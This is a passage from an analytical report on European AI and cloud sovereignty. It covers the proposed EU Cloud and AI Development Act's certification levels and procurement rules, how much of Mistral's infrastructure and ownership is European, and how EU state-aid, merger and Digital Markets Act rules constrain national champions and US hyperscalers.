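The United States would probably fail several of these conditions under its current law. The CLOUD Act conflicts with the condition on data, and the sanctions under which a judge of the International Criminal Court lost his online accounts conflict with the condition on stopping services. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026 is an example of holding back technology. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, with which the Commission discussed its plans, also have sanctions laws, so whether they meet the conditions may depend on how closely those laws match the EU's.

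"Control" means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company. France's certificate sets fixed limits on foreign shareholdings, whereas an auditor under CADA would look at shareholders, board seats, vetoes and influence through commercial or financial links. S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's technology, could probably reach level 3 if its auditor decided that its reliance on Google does not amount to control. It would not qualify for level 4, because Google directs the software's development.

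The tests do not cover where hardware comes from. The servers must be in the EU, but even at level 4 an American company can design their processors and a Taiwanese one can make them. A country that blocked chip exports could therefore stop a European cloud from expanding or replacing its machines. A stricter rule would be hard to meet because Europe has no maker of leading AI processors.

The tests also don't cover AI models. The act treats remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. A defence ministry could therefore run an American or Chinese open-weight model on a level 4 cloud. The levels would help European hosting companies such as OVHcloud more directly than model developers such as Mistral. Canada's Cohere would count as a foreign-controlled provider if it ran a service for a German ministry itself, but if Schwarz Group's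 cloud ran the same model, the provider would be German.

### Who certifies a service

A provider that wants level 1 assesses itself, publishes a statement that it meets the criteria and sends the evidence to the national authority where it has its main establishment. Small and medium-sized companies need only issue the statement, which then counts throughout the EU. For the higher levels, the process has five steps:

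1. The provider chooses and pays an auditor. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must not have audited the provider under the act in the previous ten years.
2. The auditor examines the provider's documents, premises and ownership and gives a positive or negative opinion.
3. The provider takes a positive opinion to its national authority, which has 60 days to assess the evidence.
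4. The other member states then have 60 days to object. If one of them maintains its objection, it can ask the Commission to decide.
5. The authority enters the service in a public register, and an auditor reviews it every year.

A provider that picks its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. The rules on fees and rotation limit this, but the other 26 governments' right to object is probably a better safeguard. The first decision would often fall to a country with an economic stake in the outcome. Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from Ireland, for example, so an Irish authority would probably assess companies that are among the country's largest employers and taxpayers.

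The "substantial" and "high" certificates depend on an EU cybersecurity scheme that officials have been drafting since 2019 and have not adopted. Until they adopt it, national certificates count, so the same level could require different security checks in different countries.

### One ministry's path through the rules

Suppose a justice ministry pays an American company €10 million a year to host its court files, and a little more for a website that lists court opening hours. It would go through the following steps:

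1. Within a year of the act's entry into force, the government assesses which public activities contribute to "the preservation of public order". Justice is one of the areas the act names, along with defence, policing and sectors such as energy and health. The government considers how sensitive the court files are and what would happen if a foreign state read them or the service stopped. It assigns them level 3. The website does not affect public order, so level 1 is enough.
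2. The government reports its results to the Commission within three months. If the Commission finds a level inappropriate, it can set a different one.
3. The American supplier has reached only level 2, so the ministry must move the files to another provider within 12 months.
4. The ministry looks in the public register for level 3 services and opens a tender. A level 2 provider cannot win, however good or cheap its offer.
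5. The ministry chooses among the remaining bidders on price and quality.
6. The ministry may buy a service without the required level if nothing suitable is in the register, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* stresses that the assessment remains a national task. One country could therefore put its tax records at level 2 while another put its own at level 3, at least until the Commission intervened. The proposal's article on purchasing requires bodies that contribute to public order to buy a service at "level 2, 3 or 4", but does not say it must be the level the government assigned. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, refers to the "appropriate" level. Unless the final text settles this, a ministry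 could argue that level 2 satisfies the law even after an assessment that assigned level 3.

Moving the files would raise the ministry's yearly bill to between €12.5 million and €14 million, assuming the 25–40% premium for certified services in France. If the ministry ran both systems for six months during the move, it would pay the old supplier another €5 million. The Commission expects lower overall IT costs and faster purchasing to offset public bodies' expenses. That seems optimistic unless certified services become cheaper as more governments buy them. The proposal does not define "disproportionate cost", so the ministry might argue that a 40% increase exempts it from the requirement.

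The timetable is also a problem because member states would have a year to name the authorities that certify services, and the purchasing rules would apply from the end of that year. Certification can take four months or more after an audit. Unless countries name their authorities early, the register could be almost empty when ministries first have to use it, and many ministries would have to rely on the exceptions.

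### Points for European added value

For "innovative" cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to score bidders on their contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. For example, they could give credit for software or hardware designed or made in the EU. The proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and bars these points from deciding the contract.

The points for European added value are the part of Title IV that could help a company such as Mistral directly. Suppose the justice ministry buys an AI tool for writing public leaflets, for which level 1 is enough. An American bidder scores 100 of the 105 points for price and quality and 2 for European added value, a total of 102. A European bidder scores 90 for price and quality and 14 for added value, and wins with 104. If it scored 87 instead of 90, it would lose by a point. The added-value points can therefore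 decide a contract when the bids are close, despite the rule that they must not be decisive.

### How much of the market the rules could move

The Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the European market for cloud and AI computing by 2035, up from about 15% now, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the staff study behind the proposal, forecasts that the world market will grow by more than 20% a year. If the European market grows by 20% a year for nine years, it will be about five times as large in 2035. European providers' sales would then have to grow about tenfold, or roughly 30% a year, to double their market share.

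Only levels 3 and 4 reserve contracts for European providers, or for those from recognised countries. On the Commission's estimate, these levels cover 10% of public-sector use cases. The most the reservation could be worth, as a share of the whole market, is roughly

ceiling = public sector's share of cloud spending × 10%.

If public bodies account for 20% of cloud spending, an assumed figure, the reserved contracts would make up at most 2% of the market. European companies already have some of these contracts, so their market share would rise by less than that. If they hold 15% of them, the same as their share of the whole market, the reservation would add 1.7 percentage points. Raising their market share to 30% would take 15 points.

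A group's share of use cases can differ from its share of spending, however, because a military system can cost far more than a town's booking page. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical group, which includes defence, at about 1% of use cases. If each use case at levels 3 and 4 cost three times as much as each of the others, those two levels would make up 25% of public cloud spending. The ceiling would then rise to 5% of the market, which is still only a third of the increase the Commission wants.

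Most of the increase would therefore have to come from buyers who remain free to choose an American provider. The Commission expects regulated private companies to copy public requirements. Recognition may also become commercially relevant when public customers ask for it, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Banks, energy companies and other "essential entities" under EU cybersecurity law could also carry out their own assessments, and the Commission could later make these compulsory in some sectors, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Compulsory assessments for banks would probably shift more spending than the public-sector rules.

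Other measures in Title IV could help slightly. Member states would aim to make at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchases from innovative small and medium-sized companies. The Commission could also buy services for many governments at once, charging a fee of about 2%. These joint purchases might give a smaller European provider a large enough order to expand.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the one for this proposal a negative second opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). The Commission resubmitted it on 30 April 2026, and eight days later the Board approved it but asked for further improvements. The estimates of use cases and market shares may still be reasonable, but they are forecasts by an institution that wants the law to pass.

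### Why the threshold is "public order"

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that opens many EU contracts to American and Japanese bidders has an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety", as long as they are not a disguised restriction on trade. The Commission based the threshold for levels 2 to 4 on this exception.

The Commission therefore has to keep the threshold fairly high. It could hardly claim that reserving tourism websites for European companies prevents disorder. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) lists event management, tourism marketing and general administration as activities that do not meet the threshold. The WTO's separate agreement on services has a similar exception, which governments may use only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to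 a fundamental interest of society. Court files and police databases could plausibly pass that test, since the United States has already cut off foreign customers and officials.

Other parts of the act weaken the defence. One of its stated aims is to raise European providers' market share, so the United States could argue that public order is a pretext. Two of the conditions for recognising a country, an open cloud market and equal access to public contracts, concern trade and have little to do with whether a foreign government could read a court file. American officials may also respond without waiting for a WTO ruling, since the US Trade Representative has already threatened European companies with retaliation over other digital rules.

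### Too strict, or too easy to meet?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory, according to Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026). Most of those who make this complaint are from outside the EU, while several European groups support the proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

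The charge of discrimination is partly right. Levels 3 and 4 judge a provider by who controls it, so a company with perfect security and no history of foreign orders would fail if its owner came from an unrecognised country. But American companies could compete for about 90% of public use cases if they passed the tests at level 2. The proposal's supporters can also point out that the US government helped to create the American lead. The Commission's impact assessment cites the $600 million cloud contract that Amazon won from the Central Intelligence Agency in 2013, when the industry was still young.

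European cloud companies worry that American competitors will use the levels to pass as sovereign providers. A subsidiary of Microsoft or Amazon could certify itself at level 1 and then sell to town halls with an EU label that many buyers would take as a mark of sovereignty. If auditors are lenient at level 2, the same could happen with hospitals or power grids. The Commission can reply that most public services do not need the highest protection, and that a stricter minimum would leave many public bodies without a suitable supplier. That is a good reason to let a museum use an American cloud, but a weaker reason to call the service "assured". A label naming the provider's controlling country would give the museum the same choice and more information.

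*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future (Irion and Warso, 2026), concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up an open-source European alternative, and criticises the public-order threshold. The report argues that the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as an information-security risk. A security approach leads officials to ask whether each service is safe enough, so they may approve thousands of American contracts without considering their combined effect.

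The low ceiling on reserved spending supports Irion's prediction. The Commission could loosen the link to public order, but that would weaken its defence under WTO rules. It could also do more without mentioning nationality, for example by requiring public bodies to buy open-source software or services that are easy to leave. The proposal mostly encourages open source rather than requiring it.

### Where the negotiations stand

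At the beginning of December 2026, CADA was still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the same text before it becomes law, and either can propose amendments. In November, members of the Parliament were pressing to reduce dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). René Jansen, a Dutch member of the European Committee of the Regions, is drafting an advisory opinion for the committee, which is made up of local and regional politicians. The committee's *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act* is part of the preparation for that opinion.

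The Parliament and the Council seem unlikely to reject the act outright, because both had asked for such a law before the Commission proposed it. In December 2025 the Council called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in highly critical uses, which is narrower than requiring a minimum level of sovereignty for every public body. Governments may therefore try to limit the parts of the act that would cost their ministries money or let the Commission overrule their assessments.

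The rules would apply one year after the act enters into force. If it entered into force at the start of 2028, governments would have until the start of 2029 to finish their first assessments, and many ministries would still be moving their data in 2030. This schedule fits the Commission's budget plan, in which the Commission expects to start collecting fees for joint purchasing in 2029. European providers would then have about five years of guaranteed public demand before the Commission's 2035 target date.

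## How much of a sovereign AI system is domestic

A cloud service could reach the top level of the EU's proposed scale while running an American or Chinese model on processors that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Going through a single company layer by layer can show how much of a "sovereign" system is domestic. Mistral is the obvious choice in Europe, since it now builds both data centres and models and markets all of it as sovereign AI.

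### Chips and data centres

Mistral AI says it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks, its first debt, to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors (The Next Web, *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks*, 2026). Five of the banks are French, and the French state controls two of them, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the loan as "limited recourse", which means the banks can look mainly to the data centre and its income for repayment.

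Nvidia, which sells Mistral its processors and owns some of its shares, will also use some of the site's capacity, according to Mistral's law firm, Gide. At another French site, Les Ulis, the Nvidia processors are in racks from Dell and read data through software from Vast Data, both also American companies, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026).

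Mistral AI wants up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Its announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), invites European businesses to commit to several years of computing in advance through "European Compute Units". The heads of ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts endorsed the plan, though the announcement gives no sums. Such commitments could keep the buildings, staff and profits in Europe, but a large part of the money would still go to Nvidia.

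### Microsoft as customer and distributor

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's European computing capacity, including thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which European AI companies rent from American hyperscalers. The agreement gives Mistral income to fund its expansion, but it also makes Mistral's finances depend on one foreign customer. In a shortage, European customers cannot use the processors Mistral has promised to Microsoft.

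Microsoft also distributes Mistral's models. Its customers can use them in the Azure cloud or on their own premises with no outside connection. The two companies plan to sell together, and Microsoft will help pay for trials. Mistral AI's documentation page *Cloud* lists six outside services that offer the models, which are Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Snowflake, IBM's watsonx and Outscale. Only Outscale is French. If a German insurer uses a Mistral model through Amazon, the CLOUD Act applies to Amazon, an American provider, much as it would if the model were American.

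Buying directly from Mistral has not always kept data in Europe either. Mistral processed personal data on Google's cloud only in Ireland until February 2025, when it added the United States. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, noticed that it also stopped promising to tell customers about such changes. Since August 2026 customers have been able to choose processing in Europe or the United States, although some data may still go to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Mistral's strongest protection is that customers can run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, and it reports that most do.

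### Who owns Mistral

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund managed by the investment firm EQT. Mealha (2026) notes that the valuation nearly doubled. The new shares made up at most about 14% of the company (3 ÷ 21). A year earlier ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had become the largest shareholder with about 11%, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025).

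The other investors in the 2026 round included Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, but also Nvidia, Salesforce, funds managed by BlackRock and several American venture capital firms. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital. One yardstick is France's limit on non-European ownership of certified cloud providers, which is 24% for a single shareholder and 39% for all of them together. Samsung cannot have reached 24% through this round alone. Mistral's announcement gives no shareholdings, so we cannot work out from it whether the non-European investors together hold more than 39%.

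ASML, Samsung and Nvidia, which make AI processors or the equipment and parts needed for them, own shares in Mistral. This gives them a reason to want Mistral to grow, and may help Mistral during a shortage. But Nvidia would have to obey an American export order regardless of its stake.

### French models, and a Chinese one

Models are the most domestic layer of Mistral's business. Mistral trained Large 3 from scratch. Its successor, Large 4, has a trillion parameters and uses about 52 billion of them at a time, according to Nvidia's *Mistral AI*. Nvidia offers Large 4 in a compressed format that stores each parameter in roughly half a byte, so the model takes up about 500 gigabytes. A GB300 processor has less memory than that, so a ministry needs several to run Large 4 on its own machines.

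In August 2026 Mistral also began hosting GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, the Chinese lab formerly known as Zhipu. Mistral AI's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) describes it as a model for coding and agents that Mistral serves unmodified. Because Mistral runs the model on its own infrastructure, customers don't have to send their text to Z.ai. But the model keeps whatever behaviour it learned in China, which still concerns American legislators about downloaded Chinese models.

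Mistral says it hosts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because customers need control over which model they use as well as where it runs. That definition of sovereignty is sensible for a business that wants the best tool for each job, but less reassuring for a government that wants a European replacement, because a customer of Europe's best-known AI lab may now be building on Chinese research. Mistral marked GLM-5.2 as deprecated on 29 September, less than eight weeks after listing it, and now recommends Z.ai's GLM 5.3 for new projects. Customers who want to stay up to date will need Z.ai to keep publishing models, which China's draft export controls could affect.

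Mistral is itself a foreign supplier to other countries. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* announced a partnership worth "hundreds of millions of Euros" with Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company in August 2026, without specifying who pays whom. The two companies plan to develop models that work well in Arabic, and to start with cybersecurity and voice. Mistral will also consider using HUMAIN's data centres. Both call this sovereign AI, although Saudi Arabia would rely on French expertise for some of its most advanced models.

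### The markets upstream

A new European chip designer would not free Mistral from foreign suppliers, because every designer of advanced processors uses the same few companies. Akimitsu measured concentration at each step:

| Step in making an AI processor | Largest supplier's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | 74% for the top three together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 |
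| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

Advanced packaging joins memory and a processor's computing part into one working unit. TSMC's 90% share alone gives this market a concentration index of 8,100 (90²), and any other supplier would add a little to it. A single firm also sells about 86% of finished AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no index for that market, but it must be at least about 7,400 (86²).

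A price rise matters in proportion to an input's share of total cost:

percentage rise in cost ≈ cost share × percentage rise in the input's price.

A rise in the price of gallium has a negligible effect on an AI company's costs, but processors are a much larger share of them. If processors made up half of a data centre's cost, a 20% increase in their price would raise the total by 10%. Mistral is therefore exposed to both an export ban and an ordinary price rise.

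Europe's ASML has a monopoly on the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government could use this as leverage in a dispute. But threatening to withhold the machines would not get Mistral any processors, and countries that already own the machines can keep using them.

### If a foreign supplier withdrew

Each kind of dependence fails in its own way and at its own speed.

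| What Mistral or its customer relies on | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia processors it has bought | Keep working | No spare parts or newer models |
| A rented American cloud | Stops, perhaps the same day | The customer has to move elsewhere |
| Sales through Azure, Amazon and Google | Customers there lose access | Mistral has to win them back directly |
| Microsoft's use of its data centres | Income stops | Loans become harder to repay |
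| Weights downloaded from Z.ai | Keep working | No improved versions |
| Foreign shareholders | The money they invested stays | The next round is harder to raise |

If 5% of Mistral's 13,800 processors failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 11,800 after three years, enough to go on serving customers. But its competitors would meanwhile train on newer chips, so its models would fall further behind theirs in quality. A country that wants chatbots for its tax office could tolerate this gap for much longer than one that wants a frontier lab.

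Software is harder to classify. Nvidia publishes the code of NeMo, its toolkit for building and adapting models, but charges companies for a licence to use it in products. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* gives prices starting at $4,500 per processor per year. At that rate, a company that needed the licence for 13,800 processors would pay about $62 million a year. Its engineers would have to rebuild part of their work if Nvidia stopped renewing the licence.

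A provider may also withdraw service without an order from its government. In 2025 Microsoft itself decided to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. A military that owned its servers would have faced a delay at worst.

### National models built on foreign weights

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many national projects download someone else's open-weight model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller collection of text, for example in the national language. This changes the weights slightly, and the model gets better at that language while keeping most of what it had already learned.

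Nvidia labels its fine-tuned multilingual models "sovereign-ai". One of them, Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B, adapts a small American model to Hindi. Indian start-ups use it in their services. It handles Hindi better than any model they could afford to build, and they can keep the weights. Nvidia has also trained more than 100,000 developers in India. But the label does not fit if "sovereign" means that India could make the next version without Nvidia.

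Public projects also build on foreign models. Taiwan's TAIDE has released versions based on Meta's Llama. Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch and later switched to adapting foreign ones, including Google's Gemma. The switch is slightly awkward because SEA-LION's backers justified the project partly by the "West Coast American bias" of existing models. But fine-tuning may remove some of that bias, and an adapted strong model probably serves Indonesian or Thai speakers better than a weak one that is entirely Singaporean.

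A team that only fine-tunes learns to prepare data and test results, but not how to run a large training job or choose a model's design. This is the best argument for South Korea's rule that contest entrants train their weights from scratch. The team's progress also depends on a foreign lab continuing to publish. Singh and Sengupta point out that even a domestic model may come to depend on foreign services through later updates and connections to other software, so they treat sovereignty as something a country has to maintain.

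### Sovereignty as a product

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* makes the case that suppliers have turned a political aim into something they can sell. Its researchers examined Nvidia's blog posts with the tag "sovereign" from 2019 to 2025, along with material from the large cloud companies and several model developers, and compared them with the history of oil in the Middle East. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

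1. Governments want control over AI because they fear depending on foreign companies.
2. Those companies now offer "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models, and describe sovereignty in terms of what they sell.
3. A government that buys them can show voters that it has acted.
4. The supplier keeps the technology, the updates and often the ability to cut off service.
5. So the purchase can deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce.

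Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, and leaves out where the chips come from. Mistral's funding announcement defines it as control over data, models, compute and finished systems, and leaves out who makes the hardware and who owns the supplier, both of which are weak points for Mistral.

The oil comparison is most useful for understanding skills. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation and hired historians and political scientists to help tell that story. Oil-producing countries learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while most research and engineering stayed abroad, so they still needed foreign experts after nationalising their oil. The researchers see a risk that national training programmes will likewise teach people to use Nvidia's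 tools, and they recommend that governments measure how much technology a deal transfers. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries.

They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to extract something and AI companies offer to build something. The AI buyer is also in a worse position, because a government that seized an oil field could sell its oil for decades, while one that seized a data centre would have ageing processors and would need the foreign supplier again within a few years. On the other hand, developers of open-weight models do something close to letting their hosts copy the refinery for free, which no oil company ever did.

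### Managed interdependence

Supporters of managed interdependence accept most of these facts and conclude that a country should choose its dependencies carefully, since it cannot avoid them. Singh and Sengupta note that the United States imports minerals for its chips, China uses American semiconductor technology and the EU relies on American clouds. They also warn that strict rules, such as bans on foreign cloud providers, can cut smaller economies off from good tools and varied data.

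They turn this into a formula for how open a country should be, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. Openness brings benefits that grow more slowly as it increases, while the risk grows steadily. The best level is where the last bit of openness brings as much benefit as risk:

O* = (1 − α)·g / (λ·p) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, g sets the size of the benefits, k sets how quickly they level off, p is the exposure that each unit of openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, p = 1 and k = 4, a government with λ = 0.6 should choose an openness of about 0.58. If a shock such as the June 2026 order raises λ to 1, it should reduce its openness to 0.25 but not isolate itself.

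The formula treats openness as one quantity, however, so relying on five foreign suppliers looks the same as relying on one. A government can manage its dependence much better where it has alternatives. A ministry can spread its work over French, American and Chinese models and keep copies of some of them. It cannot do this with advanced packaging, where TSMC has 90% of the market. Instead it can stockpile processors, help pay for a second supplier, or make sure its country has something other countries need.

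This also suggests that a well-managed partnership differs from the kind critics describe in whether local engineers learn to build models themselves. Saudi Arabia would have gained something lasting from the deal if HUMAIN's engineers could train the next Arabic model without Mistral. If they still needed Mistral to do it, the country would have replaced an American supplier with a French one.

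## Effects on rival firms at home, and the limits set by competition law

Supporting a national champion can harm other domestic firms, including some that might have built something better. If a champion uses its subsidy to raise the pay of scarce engineers from €200,000 to €260,000, a smaller lab that employs 20 of them must find another €1.2 million a year or lose some. Public supercomputers have a fixed number of processors, so the hours a ministry reserves for one lab are unavailable to universities and start-ups. A contract awarded without a tender denies a rival its first large customer.

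A public stake suggests to private investors that the firm will win government contracts and that ministers will not let it fail, so it can raise money more cheaply. Its rivals then look riskier, even though their products have not changed. David Sherman of the cloud network io.net told Axios that a government stake in OpenAI would hurt competition between labs, at a time when developers already faced rising prices and long queues for processors. His company sells computing power, so it has an interest in the question. A state stake can also help competition, since a well-funded champion may attract investors and engineers who later back or start other firms.

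Favoured firms can also gain influence over the rules. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, after Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied against them. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. Weaker rules would have helped other developers too, so this lobbying did domestic rivals little harm. A champion could use the same influence to seek a requirement that only it can afford to meet, such as an expensive certificate.

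### State aid

EU law limits what a member state may give to one firm. Under Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a measure is state aid if it meets four conditions:

1. It comes from the state or from money that the state controls.
2. It gives certain firms an advantage they would not get on the market.
3. It distorts competition or threatens to.
4. It is likely to affect trade between member states.

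AI labs sell across borders, so support for one nearly always meets the last two conditions. The result usually depends on whether the lab gets an advantage.

| Support for an AI lab | Is it usually state aid? |
|---|---|
| Grant to one lab | Yes |
| Loan guarantee | Yes, if the lab pays less than a private guarantor would charge |
| Supercomputer time | Yes, if the lab pays less than the market price |
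| Share purchase | No, if private investors put in substantial money on the same terms |
| Software order | No, if the price is a market price, which an open tender normally ensures |

This probably explains how Bpifrance could join Mistral's 2026 funding round alongside private investors without the Commission's permission. It also gives governments a reason to prefer shares and contracts to grants.

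Suppose a government wants to give a lab €200 million to train a model. It would go through these steps:

1. The government checks for an exemption. Support of up to €300,000 per firm over three years is too small to count. Under the exemption rules the Commission adopted in 2023, an industrial research project could receive up to €35 million, normally for no more than half its costs.
2. Since €200 million is far above these limits, the government notifies the Commission and must wait for its decision before paying.
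3. The Commission has two months for a first examination. If it has doubts, it opens a full investigation, in which rival labs can comment.
4. The Commission considers whether the lab needs the money, whether a smaller sum would be enough, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition.
5. If the government pays without approval, a rival can go to a national court. If the Commission later finds the aid incompatible with EU law, it orders the government to recover the money with interest.

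Recovery could bankrupt a lab that had already spent the money on computing.

The EU treaty's general ban on state aid has an exception for an "important project of common European interest". At least four member states normally have to take part, the firms must pay part of the cost, and the benefits must reach beyond the participants. Governments may then cover the whole funding gap, the amount by which a project's costs exceed its expected income. If training a model costs an AI lab €800 million and the lab expects income worth €650 million in today's money, the gap is €150 million, so a €200 million grant would be too much. Because the lab has a reason to underestimate its income, the Commission can require it to repay some of the aid if it earns more than forecast. In December 2023 the Commission used this exception to approve up to €1.2 billion in aid from seven countries to 19 companies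 developing cloud technology.

The exception suits a group of firms better than a single champion, because several countries have to agree and the participants must share some of what they learn. The main weakness of state-aid control is that it does little about inequality between countries. In January 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, told ministers that Germany had 53% and France 24% of the aid approved under the crisis rules then in force. Relaxing the rules for AI could therefore help the champions of large countries at the expense of labs in small ones.

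Rival firms have less protection outside the EU. The United States has no comparable system, and the World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement covers goods but not services, so a foreign lab has little legal recourse against a subsidised chatbot.

### The Siemens–Alstom merger and the new merger guidelines

Governments can also try to create a champion by merging existing firms. In September 2017 Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom agreed to combine their rail businesses. According to DW's *EU blocks Siemens-Alstom merger*, the new group would have been based in France, with yearly sales of about €15.3 billion, and its promoters called it a "European Champion" that could rival China's CRRC. The French and German governments strongly supported the merger, but the Commission blocked it on 6 February 2019.

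The Commission expected the Siemens-Alstom merger to raise prices for signalling systems and very high-speed trains. In response, the companies offered remedies including a licence for high-speed technology. The Commission said the licence was too restrictive for the buyer to develop a competing train, according to Railway Age's *EC blocks Siemens-Alstom merger*. The law firm MWE explains that the Commission gave no weight to CRRC's possible entry into Europe because it was too uncertain. Siemens (2019) answered that the offers had resolved every concern and that several established European firms wanted to buy the businesses on offer.

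The dispute was partly about whose interests should count. A merged company might have won more orders in Asia, but European railways, and eventually their passengers, would have paid more because it faced less competition at home. Two weeks after the decision, the French and German economy ministers proposed letting EU governments overrule such decisions, but this did not become law. Alstom still grew by buying the train business of Canada's Bombardier in 2021, with the Commission's conditional approval.

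On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they explain when greater scale helps competition and how to distinguish it from harmful market power. The Commission will also consider benefits to innovation and investment that take longer to appear, and an "Innovation Shield" will provide more certainty for harmless deals involving start-ups. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the rules would help European companies "achieve the scale they need to become global champions".

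The practical change may be smaller than that suggests. The law firm Reed Smith noted in *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* that the April draft left the legal test unchanged and that the Commission would assess most deals much as before. The Commission will still block mergers that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026). It would probably still block the Siemens-Alstom merger, because its main objection was to higher prices in Europe.

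Some critics think merger control was already too weak. Barbini and Renié (2026), in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between prices and costs. Some mergers may still help, but the average effect is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that a bigger firm will innovate more.

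For AI models, merger rules are a minor obstacle. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in 2025, so merging with a rival of the same size would add at most 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 points to the HHI, well under the 100-point increase that concerns US agencies. Two European labs could probably have merged even under the old guidelines. The new guidelines may matter more when a foreign company wants to buy a European lab, because they explain when a national government may intervene in a deal that raises no competition problem. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the draft also aims to tighten the rules on acquisitions by dominant companies, which could apply to a hyperscaler.

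### Constraining Amazon and Microsoft

Competition authorities can also limit what the largest firms do, without building up a rival. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". A platform normally qualifies if, among other things, it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that cloud companies fell outside this test because they mostly sell to businesses under contract, which makes individual users hard to count.

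The Commission can designate a platform that does not meet these thresholds after a market investigation. On 18 November 2025 it opened separate investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure, and whether the DMA suits cloud computing. On 8 December 2026 it designated AWS and Azure, the first cloud services under the act. Its reasons, given in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, are that they are the EU's two largest cloud providers, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave. The Commission adds that their large investments in AI reinforce this position.

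The two companies have six months to comply or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. They must let customers move their data continuously to another provider, and may not stop customers from switching between software services that run on their clouds. These rules could help a company that wants to use Mistral's model without leaving AWS, or to leave AWS altogether. But Kirkwood notes that few of the act's other duties fit cloud computing, and the investigation into that question is still open. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would go to court and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google.

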